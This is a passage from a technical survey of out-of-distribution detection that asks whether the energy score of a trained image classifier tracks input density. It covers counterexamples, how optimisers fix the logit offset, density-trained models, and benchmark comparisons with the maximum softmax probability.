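Expanding the squares gives −x²/2 + 2x − 2 and −x²/2 − 2x − 2. The term −x²/2 is common to both logits, so removing it doesn't affect the class probabilities. This leaves the linear logits 2x − 2 and −2x − 2, which a single-layer network can compute. The loss on each input is unchanged, but the energy score becomes log p(x) + 1.612 + x²/2.

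| x | log p(x) | S(x), quadratic logits | S(x), linear logits | MSP, either classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.92 | −1.31 | −1.31 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1.61 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.9997 |
| 4 | −3.61 | −2.00 | 6.00 | 0.9999999 |
| 10 | −33.61 | −32.00 | 18.00 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The density is highest at x = 2, followed by 0, 4 and 10. The linear classifier's energy score ranks 10 first and 0 last, although values like 10 almost never occur in the data. The score keeps growing as x moves away from both classes, because the classifier assigns an ever higher probability to the nearer class.

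Morteza and Li criticise the MSP for being close to 1 at inputs above 4 or below −4, where the density is low. The linear classifier's energy score has the same fault in this example, because the classifier's logits have the form (a, −a) apart from a constant, and for logits of that form the two scores rank inputs identically. Any advantage of energy over the MSP here would have to come from the x²/2 term, which the loss can't determine.

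For the linear classifier, even the equation log p(x) = S(x) − log Z fails, because Z, the integral of $e^{2x-2} + e^{-2x-2}$ over all x, is infinite, so the logits define no density. Pixel values are bounded, which would normally make Z finite, but the resulting density can still be wrong. If x can only lie between −10 and 10, the linear logits define a density with 86% of its probability within 1 unit of the two ends, where a data point has about a one in a trillion chance of falling.

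The same class probabilities can also come from different data. Suppose the two classes have means of 4 and −4 and a variance of 2. The log odds between the classes are still 4x, so the optimal class probabilities are unchanged. In the original data, x = 2 is 7.4 times as dense as x = 4, while in the new data x = 4 is 2.7 times as dense as x = 2. The linear classifier is optimal for both datasets, and its energy score ranks x = 4 above x = 2 in both cases, which matches the new density but not the original. No score that depends only on the class probabilities can match both densities, and the loss does not constrain the part of the energy score that doesn't depend on them.

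### Whether the offset could still be favourable

The counterexample refutes the claim that cross-entropy guarantees alignment with the density, but it doesn't show that the energy scores of real networks are badly aligned. Training produces one network with one offset, and the architecture and optimiser might tend to produce offsets that make the energy score useful.

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) offers some support for this reply. It studies the gradients of a logit with respect to an image's pixels, which measure how the logit changes when each pixel changes slightly. Researchers use these gradients to see which parts of an image matter to a classifier. Adding the same arbitrary function of the input to every logit can make the gradients arbitrary while leaving the loss unchanged. In ordinary networks,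 however, the gradients are highly structured and often highlight the relevant object. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that standard training unintentionally brings the density implied by the logits closer to the real one.

To test the connection, they added a penalty that pushes the gradients of the logits towards those of the log density of the data. With an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, better alignment made the logit gradients more structured and more informative, and worse alignment had the opposite effect. The penalty also reduced classification accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%, although other settings reduced it less. Alignment can therefore produce structured gradients, but ordinary networks might have them for another reason. Since the penalty could improve the alignment, ordinary training had left it incomplete.

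A classifier's architecture can rule out a good offset or make one easier to obtain. If the logits are linear in x, they cannot supply the missing −x²/2. Burapacheep and Li instead constrain the network's final feature vectors to length 1. The squared length, which corresponds to x² in the two-Gaussian example, is then the same for every input, so dropping it from the logits changes the score only by a constant. They prove that the resulting score ranks inputs by the density of their features, provided that the classes are equally common and that each class's features follow a specified distribution around its centre, with the same spread for every class. This is not the density of the images, and cross-entropy training doesn't ensure that the features have the assumed distribution.

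A detector also doesn't need to follow the density to be useful. In the original two-Gaussian data, a density detector set to accept 95% of familiar inputs accepts everything between about −3.64 and 3.64, while a detector based on the linear energy score, set to the same rate, accepts everything except the interval from about −0.43 to 0.43. The density detector therefore catches unfamiliar inputs near 10 that the energy detector misses, but it misses those very close to 0, midway between the classes, which the energy detector catches. Whether the energy score ranks inputs usefully depends on which unfamiliar inputs arrive and on the offset the network ends up with, neither of which the density argument determines.

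## What fixes the score in trained networks

The loss does not constrain the overall level of an input's logits, which is instead determined by the initial weights and the optimiser. With plain gradient descent and enough weight decay, the mean logit ends up close to zero for every input, and the energy score then adds no information beyond the class probabilities.

### Why the class weights sum to zero

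With the usual linear last layer, $f_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each class's weights and bias is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \left(p(k \mid x) - \delta_{ky}\right) h(x), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k} = p(k \mid x) - \delta_{ky}$$

where $\delta_{ky}$ is 1 for the correct class y and 0 for the others. These are the gradients for the logits, multiplied by the feature vector h(x) in the case of the weights. The logit gradients sum to zero over the classes, so the weight and bias gradients do too, for every training example and therefore for every batch.

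Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes small steps against the loss gradient on random batches, therefore changes the individual class vectors but not their sum. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives this as a conservation law from the fact that shifting all the logits by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) derives it for the output layer of language models and adds that momentum makes no difference, because it only combines past gradients that each sum to zero across the classes.

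Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and the loss gradient doesn't oppose this shrinkage in the sum. Kunin and colleagues show that the sum decays as $e^{-\lambda t}$ regardless of the data, where λ is the strength of the weight decay and t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. They measured the sums in VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, during training on Tiny ImageNet, and the measurements matched the formula almost perfectly.

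Training can end before the sum vanishes. After 39,000 steps without momentum at a constant learning rate of 0.1, 68% of the initial sum remains if λ is 0.0001, 14% if it is 0.0005, and almost none if it is 0.005.

### The energy score of a centred classifier

If the class vectors and the biases both sum to zero, the mean logit is zero for every input, including an X-ray shown to a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks. The energy score is the mean logit minus the average log-probability of the classes, so only the second part remains:

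$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_k \log p(k \mid x) = \log K + \sum_k \frac{1}{K} \log \frac{1/K}{p(k \mid x)}$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution and the prediction. It is zero when all classes are equally likely and grows as the prediction moves away from uniform, so the lowest possible energy score is log K.

As a check, the exponentials of the logits 2, −1 and −1 add up to 8.125, whose logarithm is 2.095. The class probabilities are 0.909, 0.045 and 0.045. Their logarithms are −0.095, −3.095 and −3.095, and the negative of their average is also 2.095.

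This result is a derivation, and it undercuts a common reason for preferring energy to the MSP. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) attributes the use of the maximum logit to a concern that softmax might reduce the differences between in-distribution and OOD inputs. *TriScore* attributes energy's advantage over the MSP in many large-scale settings to its preserving "logit-scale information". But softmax doesn't remove the spread of the logits, since doubling them all changes the class probabilities. It removes only their mean. If the mean is always zero, the class probabilities determine every logit:

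$$f_k(x) = \log p(k \mid x) - \frac{1}{K} \sum_j \log p(j \mid x)$$

To give the photograph the same class probabilities as the logits 4, 2 and 1, a centred classifier must output the logits 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33, which give an energy score of 1.84.

The energy score can still be a better detector than the MSP, because it uses the class probabilities differently. Predictions of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.9, 0.0999, 0.0001) have the same MSP, but a centred classifier gives them energy scores of 2.03 and 3.87. The scores differ because the energy score of a centred classifier is the negative average of the log-probabilities, which is very sensitive to classes with probabilities near zero. With only two classes, predictions with the same MSP also have the same energy score, because the centred logits have the form (a, −a).

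Liu and colleagues got worse results at a temperature of 1000. The mean logit can explain this only if the logits in their network were not fully centred.

### When an offset remains

Leftover biases are harmless because they add the same constant to every input's score. A leftover sum of class vectors matters more because the amount it adds depends on the input's features.

Without weight decay on the last layer, SGD preserves the sum of the class weight vectors, which is random at initialization. The mean logit is then the dot product of the feature vector and a fixed random vector. For ten classes, initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.025 and a feature vector with a norm of 10, its typical size is about 0.08, compared with a difference of 4.08 between the energy scores of the CIFAR-10 and SVHN images in Liu and colleagues' illustration. Training doesn't adapt the features to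 the random vector, because adding the same vector to every class's weights doesn't change the gradient that reaches the features. Energy therefore keeps the mean logit, which softmax discards, but the mean logit is only a small random projection of the features, and nothing makes it track the input density.

Larger offsets can come from the optimiser. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. Different classes get different divisors, so their steps no longer cancel. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained nine pairs of language models with 125 million to 760 million parameters. With standard Adam, the length of the average output vector was 63% to 82% of the average length of the individual vectors. With a modified Adam that has a common divisor for all output tokens, it was 1% to 3%. This is strong evidence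 that the separate divisors move the average output vector away from zero.

Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, measured the sum of the class vectors in small image classifiers across more than 3,900 training runs. They compared two ways of applying weight decay. Coupled weight decay adds the shrinkage to the gradient before the optimiser processes it, while decoupled weight decay shrinks the weights separately. These are the results for a nine-layer network trained on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images:

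| Optimiser | Weight decay | Final size of the weight sum | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Coupled | 0.0002 | Fell by more than 99.5% |
| SGDW | Decoupled | 0.55 | Fell by 68.9% |
| Adam | Coupled | 0.34 | Fell by 80.6% |
| AdamW | Decoupled | 5.33 | Rose by well over 100% |

A simplified version of AdamW that uses only the sign of each gradient shows why the sum grows in magnitude. With ten classes, a feature typical of the correct class raises that class's weight by one unit and lowers the other nine by one unit each, so the sum falls by eight units instead of staying the same. Zhao and colleagues prove that, with fixed and fully symmetric features, each component of the sum settles at a magnitude of (K − 2)/λ, so weaker weight decay leaves a larger offset.

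They also moved gradually from AdamW to Adam while keeping the total weight decay constant. The sum shrank steadily, but validation accuracy hardly changed. Networks that classify equally well can therefore have very different offsets. The experiments measured weights and features, not OOD detection, so they don't show whether AdamW's offset improves or worsens the energy score. The derivation also doesn't cover CLIP, whose class vectors come from a text encoder, or training that penalizes the log-sum-exp, as some language-model training does.

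Zhao and colleagues studied the sum because it must go to zero for neural collapse to occur. In neural collapse, the features of each class converge to a single point late in training, and the points and class vectors form a symmetric arrangement. If the collapse were complete and the biases equal, every training image would have the same logits in a different order, such as (2, −1, −1) or (−1, 2, −1), and therefore the same energy score. The score then could not reflect any differences in density among the training images. The SGD network in the table collapsed only partly, since its measure of spread within classes fell by 99.3% but its measure of asymmetry between classes fell by only 63%.

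### Feature length

In a centred classifier without biases, lengthening the feature vector multiplies all the logits by the same factor, just as lowering the temperature of the softmax does. Take the logits 2, −1 and −1 again:

| Feature length | Logits | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.691 | 1.37 |
| Original | 2, −1, −1 | 0.909 | 2.09 |
| Double | 4, −2, −2 | 0.995 | 4.00 |
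| Four times | 8, −4, −4 | 0.99999 | 8.00 |

The energy score always increases with the length of the feature vector in such a classifier. Its rate of increase is the average of the logits per unit of length, weighted by the class probabilities. Larger logits get larger weights, so this average can't be lower than the plain average, which is zero. The MSP also increases with length, so the two scores rank inputs in the same order when their features point in the same direction. The rankings can differ when the features point in different directions, because for long vectors the energy score approaches the maximum logit, while the MSP depends on the gap between the largest logits.

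Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) report in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that trained networks often produce longer feature vectors for in-distribution inputs than for OOD ones. *T2FNorm* (2023) attributes this to units that respond to features of the training classes and stay near zero when those features are absent. If this is right, the energy score partly measures how many of these features an image contains.

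But the pattern has exceptions. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) notes that unrecognisable or adversarial images can also activate a network's filters. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) observes that OOD feature vectors can be long enough to raise the maximum logit. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds that feature lengths in some models violate the assumptions of length-based detectors. It also shows that length can have the opposite effect on the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input's features lie from the training classes. When the researchers halved the length of the OOD features, this detector accepted all of them as familiar.

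A feature vector's length is also a doubtful proxy for density. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) fitted a density model to a classifier's features and found no correlation between a feature vector's length and its estimated density. A correlation appeared only when the model was fitted to features rescaled to length 1. Both results concern the density of features, not of images.

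*Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) improves the energy score by multiplying all of an input's logits by a factor before computing the energy. The factor is the squared ratio of the sum of all the input's features to the sum of its largest few. Scaling all the features equally doesn't change the factor, so it adds information about how evenly the activity is spread across them. In-distribution inputs tend to get larger factors. The average FPR95 fell from 26.55% to 12.13% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, and from 68.45% to 37.55% for one trained on CIFAR-100.

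Xu and Yang (2026), in *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that a few products of a weight and a feature dominate each logit, and that out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs can trigger the same products. They capped these products during training. For CIFAR-10, the energy score's average AUROC rose from 87.58% to 91.57% on near-OOD images and from 91.21% to 94.55% on far-OOD images. For a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the near-OOD result barely changed. Xu and Yang justify using energy by its supposed alignment with the input density, but they attribute its errors to which weights an image activates.

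### Growth far from the data

The link between length and energy has an extreme consequence in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) starts from the fact that such a network is piecewise linear. The network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and in each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

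As α grows, the point αx moves away from the origin in a straight line and eventually enters a region it never leaves. There, each logit has the form $\alpha s_k + a_k$, with a fixed slope $s_k$ and constant $a_k$, so the logit with the largest slope exceeds the others by a growing margin. Hein and colleagues prove that the MSP tends to 1 in almost every direction if no two classes have the same linear part in any region.

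By the same reasoning, the energy score eventually grows at the rate of the largest slope. In a centred classifier the slopes sum to zero, so the largest is positive unless all of them are zero. For slopes of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 and constants of zero, the energy score is 3.02 at α = 10 and 30.00 at α = 100. No density can keep growing in almost every direction. The linear classifier for two Gaussians was the simplest example of this failure.

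An offset can prevent the growth. Subtracting 0.4 from each slope gives −0.1, −0.5 and −0.6. The MSP would still tend to 1, but the energy score would fall to −10 at α = 100 and a detector would reject the input. Energy would be much better than the MSP at detecting inputs far from the data. Cross-entropy doesn't favour this offset over one that makes the score grow even faster.

These derivations assume unbounded inputs. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded, although the same technique can in principle find images with high-confidence predictions. How the score behaves far from the data also depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on the distance to stored training points, give nearly uniform predictions there. The logits all approach zero, so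 the energy score approaches log K instead of growing.

### Offsets between classes

The offsets so far are the same for every class but differ between inputs. Trained networks can also have offsets, such as biases, that depend only on the class. Cross-entropy fixes the sum of the biases, but it can raise one class's bias and lower another's, for instance because the first class is more common in the training data. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out that an OOD input is harder to detect if the network assigns it to a class with a large bias or long weight vector.

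To correct for this, *TriScore* subtracts class averages from the logits, estimated on up to 5,000 in-distribution images. Suppose the averages are 1, 0 and 0. Inputs with logits (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0) both have an energy score of 5.01 before the subtraction. Afterward, the first input's score drops to 4.04, while the second's stays at 5.01. Unlike an offset shared by all classes, this correction changes the class probabilities. It also doesn't remove any shared offset that varies between inputs, so it can't repair the density argument.

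Averaged over four ImageNet classifiers, the correction didn't help. On ordinary OOD images, the AUROC was 81.27% with the correction and 81.82% without it. On images altered to fool the classifier, it was 60.77% with the correction and 60.97% without it. The researchers therefore present the corrected energy as one component of a combined detector, not a replacement for the standard score. ImageNet's classes are roughly similar in size, so the correction might matter more for a classifier trained on classes of very unequal size.

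## Tests with models whose density is fitted or trained

The case for the energy score depends on the assumptions that the score follows input density and that a score that does so is a good detector. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee the first. Researchers have tested the second with scores designed to estimate density, either by fitting a density to a trained network's features or by training the network itself as a density model.

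### Gaussians fitted to a network's features

After their two-Gaussian counterexample, Morteza and Li proposed a detector called GEM (Gaussian mixture based energy measurement). It takes the feature vector h(x) from the layer before the logits and fits one Gaussian per class, with a separate mean $u_k$ for each class and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. It then computes

$$g_k(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(h(x) - u_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - u_k), \qquad \mathrm{GEM}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{g_k(x)}$$

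GEM is the energy formula with $g_k$ in place of the logits. Each $g_k$ is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the features lie from a class mean relative to their usual spread. If each class's features are Gaussian with the same covariance, and the classes are equally common, GEM equals the log density of the features (not of the images) plus a constant.

Morteza and Li tested GEM on a 40-layer network and averaged the results over six collections of OOD images (all values in %):

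| Score | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.04 | 90.90 | 80.41 | 75.53 |
| Energy | 33.01 | 91.88 | 73.60 | 79.56 |
| Mahalanobis | 36.96 | 93.24 | 57.01 | 82.70 |
| GEM | 37.21 | 93.23 | 57.03 | 82.67 |

GEM detects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs much better than the energy score on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, GEM has a higher AUROC, meaning it ranks inputs better overall, but it also has a higher FPR95, so it accepts more OOD inputs at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

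The gain on CIFAR-100 probably doesn't come from following the density. The Mahalanobis detector uses only the largest of the $g_k$, and Morteza and Li prove that it does not follow the feature density exactly, yet its results are within 0.3 percentage points of GEM's throughout. Morteza and Li attribute this to the same log K bound that limits the gap between the energy score and the maximum logit. Both detectors use the means and covariance of the features, which the logits don't contain, and this is the likelier source of their advantage over energy. Liu and colleagues report an even lower FPR95 for the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-100, 54.04%.

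Morteza and Li also simulated data with a known density. Each class was a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and the class means lay 10 units from the origin at right angles to one another. The OOD inputs had the same spread but were centred on the origin. Even with the exact density, GEM's FPR95 got worse as the number of dimensions rose from 100 to 1000.

The density counts random variation in every dimension, including those that don't help distinguish familiar inputs from OOD ones. In d dimensions, a familiar input's squared distance from its class mean is d on average, with a standard deviation of √(2d), which is 14 for 100 dimensions and 45 for 1000. An OOD input's squared distance from any given class mean is only 100 larger on average. With ten classes, a normal approximation puts GEM's FPR95 at about 1% for 100 dimensions, a third for 512 and more than half for 1000.

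An ordinary linear classifier does far better on these data. Its logits are $\mu_k \cdot x - |\mu_k|^2/2$, where $\mu_k$ is the mean of class k. These have the same form as the linear logits in the two-Gaussian counterexample, so their energy score doesn't follow the density. In this simulation, however, it equals

$$S(x) = \log \sum_k e^{\mu_k \cdot x - |\mu_k|^2/2} = \log \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)} + \log K$$

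where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the densities of familiar and OOD inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no detector can beat the ratio of the two densities. The FPR95 of this energy score is practically zero in any number of dimensions. The match is partly luck, because it would disappear if all the data moved by the same vector. But in this case the energy score beats the exact density because it departs from it.

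### Training the energy as a density

The density training of joint energy-based models (JEM) lowers the energy score on samples from the model itself. To draw a sample, Grathwohl and colleagues repeat the following update 20 times:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \frac{\partial S(x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \sigma \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is random Gaussian noise, α is 1 and σ is 0.01. Each run usually starts from one of 10,000 stored samples, but 5% of the time from uniform noise. The theory guarantees correct samples only after infinitely many steps of suitably shrinking size, so 20 steps of fixed size give approximate samples. The unknown Z also makes the quality of the learned density hard to check.

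The table gives AUROCs in % for networks trained on CIFAR-10. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces.

| Network and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, log p(x) | 67 | 67 | 75 |
| JEM, MSP | 89 | 87 | 79 |
| Ordinary classifier of Grathwohl and colleagues, MSP | 93 | 85 | 62 |
| Ordinary classifier of Liu and colleagues, energy | 91 | 87 | 78 |

The two JEM scores give the cleanest comparison because they come from the same network. The one trained to be a log density is the worse detector on all three collections. JEM's log p(x) is its energy score minus a constant, so the energy score reached 67% on SVHN with density training and 91% without it.

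The comparison between networks is less reliable because some of the difference in detection may come from the architecture or the accuracy rather than the density training. JEM used a 28-layer network without batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, and classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Liu and colleagues' network classified 94.8% correctly.

Liu and colleagues' published table of these results omits the ordinary classifier's MSP, which scored 93% on SVHN, higher than energy. The table also includes two other generative models, Glow and IGEBM, with AUROCs of 64% and 43% on SVHN. Those two figures match the MSP results in Grathwohl and colleagues' paper. The models' log densities scored 7% and 63%, so the table's entries for Glow and IGEBM don't compare energy with a density.

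In *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein (2021) compared later hybrids that all used the same architecture. One of these, the Energy-Prior Network (EPN), trains the energy as a density but also treats the exponentiated logits as parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities. Elflein trained the networks on FashionMNIST and used Japanese characters (KMNIST), digits (MNIST) and letters (NotMNIST) as OOD images. A further test used KMNIST images with pixel values left between 0 and 255 rather than rescaled. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 50% at chance when the two sets are the same size.

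| Model and score | KMNIST | MNIST | NotMNIST | Unscaled KMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 97.54 | 88.35 | 88.56 | 33.71 |
| JEM, density | 48.94 | 78.75 | 79.24 | 95.14 |
| EPN-M, density | 79.90 | 91.84 | 78.36 | 100.00 |
| EPN-V, density | 94.31 | 85.53 | 89.69 | 100.00 |

On the ordinary images, JEM's density does worse than the MSP in every comparison, while each of the two versions of EPN does better in some and worse in others. Density training has a clear advantage only on the unscaled images, which lie far outside the range of the training data. An energy score fine-tuned against uniform noise got 30.69% on those images, the lowest possible value for two equally large sets (1 − log 2), because essentially every OOD image scored above every familiar one.

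The density also worked well on Segment, a small tabular dataset from which Elflein held out one class as OOD. JEM reached 99.94% and the MSP 50.60%. These data have a few dozen features at most, so a density is much easier to learn than for images. On most datasets in the thesis, however, energy-based models had no inherent advantage over other density estimators.

Sustek and colleagues trace the instability of JEM training to poor samples, whose energy scores can be far below those of real images. Lowering these scores further does not counterbalance the rising scores of the training images, so training diverges. To fix this, they put real images and samples into one batch and weight each by a softmax over the batch. If all the samples are poor, they get almost no weight, and the density part of the update nearly vanishes.

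The stabilised models classified images more accurately than the original JEM while generating images of similar quality. But they classified as well or slightly better when trained without generated samples, so learning to generate images can't explain the gain. The weighting also changes what the model learns, because it lowers the scores of likely samples more than the true density gradient would. Stable training alone therefore doesn't make the energy score match the input density more closely.

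### Density as separation from noise

A poor detection result could mean that the model learned the density badly or that density is the wrong target. Bitterwolf and colleagues suspect the target, because ranking inputs by density is equivalent to separating training images from uniform random noise. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the noise has density 1 everywhere. If λ is the ratio of noise to training images, the probability that x is a training image is

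$$p(\text{in} \mid x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + \lambda}$$

This always increases with p(x), so the two rankings are identical.

To see how such scores fare on real images, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 without labels. PixelCNN++ builds up an image's likelihood pixel by pixel, and a variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress and reconstruct images. The third model is a classifier trained to separate CIFAR-10 from uniform noise. The AUROCs in % were:

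| Score | Uniform noise | SVHN | Classrooms | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ likelihood | 100.00 | 7.14 | 89.02 | 57.77 | 52.96 |
| VAE likelihood | 100.00 | 20.98 | 83.03 | 48.05 | 51.32 |
| Classifier against noise | 100.00 | 71.22 | 34.67 | 35.07 | 47.32 |

All three models separate CIFAR-10 from noise perfectly and are close to chance on CIFAR-100. PixelCNN++ has an AUROC of 7.14% on SVHN, which means it assigned the house number a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 image in about 93% of pairs. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on SVHN to about 93% but lower it on classrooms to about 11%.

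The three scores differ widely, although they should agree if each model reached its ideal solution. Bitterwolf and colleagues explain that uniform noise almost never produces anything like a photograph, so training barely constrains the models on real images outside the training set. The classifier's loss fell to almost zero within a few epochs. The results support their doubts about density estimates in practice, but don't establish how the true density of CIFAR-10 images would perform.

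One proposed fix divides the likelihood by that of a second model, trained on images with some pixels randomly changed, to cancel the influence of the background. Its inventors reported an AUROC of 93.1% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but Bitterwolf and colleagues got 12.57% using the inventors' code and settings.

In high dimensions, an input with high density can be unlike typical samples, even when the density is known exactly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 pixel values. A Gaussian with that many dimensions and variance 1 in each has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all its samples lie about 55 units away. The log density at the centre is about 1536 higher than at a typical sample, so a density detector would accept the centre as familiar even though samples almost never fall near it.

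Grathwohl and colleagues tried to address this by scoring how quickly the log density changes around an image. They expected rapid change around unusual images, so the score treats images with smaller gradients as more familiar. It raised JEM's AUROC on SVHN from 67% to 83%, still below the 89% from JEM's MSP. For Glow, it gave 95% on SVHN but 29% on CelebA. The reasoning also fails for the Gaussian, because the gradient is zero at the centre, so the centre is again rated most familiar.

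### Density in a learned representation

The density of an input also depends on the coordinates that describe it. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so x = 1 is twice as dense as x = 0.5. Recording x³ instead loses no information, but the same two points now have densities of 0.67 and 1.33, respectively, so a density detector ranks them in the opposite order. An input's energy score doesn't change with the coordinates, so it can't match the density ranking in all of them.

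Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this dependence to defend density as a detector. If OOD inputs are spread uniformly, $p_{\text{out}}$ is constant, so ranking inputs by $p_{\text{in}}$ is the same as ranking them by the optimal ratio $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$, and density has the highest possible AUROC. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite the same mathematical fact against density. The two groups disagree about whether OOD inputs can be uniform. OOD inputs plainly aren't uniform in pixel space, but Järve and colleagues conjecture that some transformation can always make them so.

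Even if the conjecture were true, it would have limited practical use. A transformation that spreads out house numbers evenly might not do the same for textures or faces, and finding the right one requires information about the OOD inputs that is normally unavailable.

Järve and colleagues tested a narrower question, whether density works better on a classifier's features than on pixels. They trained a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise step by step, on the features before the logits in 18-layer classifiers. The trained model defines a smooth path from each feature vector to a point in a Gaussian distribution. The log density of the features is the log density of that endpoint plus a correction for how the path stretches or compresses the space around it. They tested both this log density and the endpoint term alone. The maximum logit is the closest available comparison to energy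 (AUROC in %).

| Score | CIFAR-10 near / far | CIFAR-100 near / far | ImageNet-200 near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion log density | 87.29 / 91.74 | 76.23 / 79.38 | 52.24 / 63.83 |
| Endpoint term only | 89.36 / 92.54 | 75.87 / 78.05 | 59.09 / 71.05 |
| Single Gaussian | 69.24 / 75.40 | 70.48 / 67.21 | 70.89 / 77.19 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 / 91.10 | 81.05 / 79.67 | 82.90 / 91.11 |

On CIFAR-10, the log density of the features is about as good a detector as the maximum logit. It reaches 93.28% on SVHN, compared with 7.14% for the PixelCNN++ likelihood of the pixels. Using features instead of pixels therefore removes the best-known failure of density detectors, although the features come from a network trained with class labels, and PixelCNN++ was trained without them.

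The results are weaker with more classes. On ImageNet-200, the log density is close to chance at detecting near-OOD images and does worse than a single Gaussian fitted to the same features. Järve and colleagues suggest that their diffusion model was too small or needed more training. If so, the weak results are due more to the estimator than to the use of density as a target. On both CIFAR datasets, the diffusion model beat the Gaussian and the other simple estimators they tried, which fits their view that better density estimates improve detection.

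The endpoint term beats the full log density in four of the six comparisons, but without the correction it is no longer the density of the features. Their most consistent score isn't a density either. It is based on how well the diffusion model predicts added noise when conditioned on each of the classifier's five most likely classes, and whether one class stands out. On ImageNet-200 it reached 80.93% for near-OOD images and 85.72% for far-OOD images, well above the log density but below the maximum logit.

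## Comparisons of energy and softmax probability on trained image classifiers

The energy score could detect unfamiliar images better than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) even if it doesn't follow the input density. To test this directly, one can compute both scores from the same trained network and compare how well they separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Both scores use the same logits, so any difference in detection must come from how they combine those logits.

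### The original experiment

Liu and colleagues used WideResNets, residual networks with unusually wide layers, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their six OOD datasets were textures, SVHN house numbers and four sets of scenes. LSUN-Crop and LSUN-Resize come from the same collection of scene photographs, but LSUN-Crop contains small sections of the photographs and LSUN-Resize contains shrunken copies. Each cell below gives the MSP result, then the energy result, both in %.

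| OOD images | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28 → 52.79 | 88.50 → 85.22 | 83.29 → 79.41 | 73.34 → 76.28 |
| SVHN | 48.49 → 35.59 | 91.89 → 90.96 | 84.59 → 85.82 | 71.44 → 73.99 |
| Places365 | 59.48 → 40.14 | 88.20 → 89.89 | 82.84 → 80.56 | 73.78 → 75.44 |
| LSUN-Crop | 30.80 → 8.26 | 95.65 → 98.35 | 66.54 → 35.32 | 83.79 → 93.53 |
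| LSUN-Resize | 52.15 → 27.58 | 91.37 → 94.24 | 82.42 → 79.47 | 75.38 → 79.23 |
| iSUN | 56.03 → 33.68 | 89.83 → 92.62 | 82.80 → 81.04 | 75.46 → 78.91 |
| Average | 51.04 → 33.01 | 90.90 → 91.88 | 80.41 → 73.60 | 75.53 → 79.56 |

On CIFAR-10, switching to energy reduced the average FPR95 by 18 percentage points, and FPR95 fell on all six collections. The average AUROC rose by only 1 point, and AUROC fell on Textures and SVHN. The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 97.92% to 97.83%.

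On CIFAR-100, energy lowered the average FPR95 by 6.8 points, but LSUN-Crop accounts for about three quarters of that reduction. The average reduction on the other five collections was 1.9 points, and FPR95 rose on SVHN. AUROC improved more evenly, rising on every collection, and the average gain without LSUN-Crop was still 2.9 points.

How the images were prepared mattered more than which score was used. For the CIFAR-100 network, the energy score failed to flag 35% of the cropped LSUN images and 79% of the shrunken ones. Its advantage over the MSP was 31 points on the cropped images and 3 points on the shrunken ones. An average over six image collections therefore depends heavily on which six the researchers chose.

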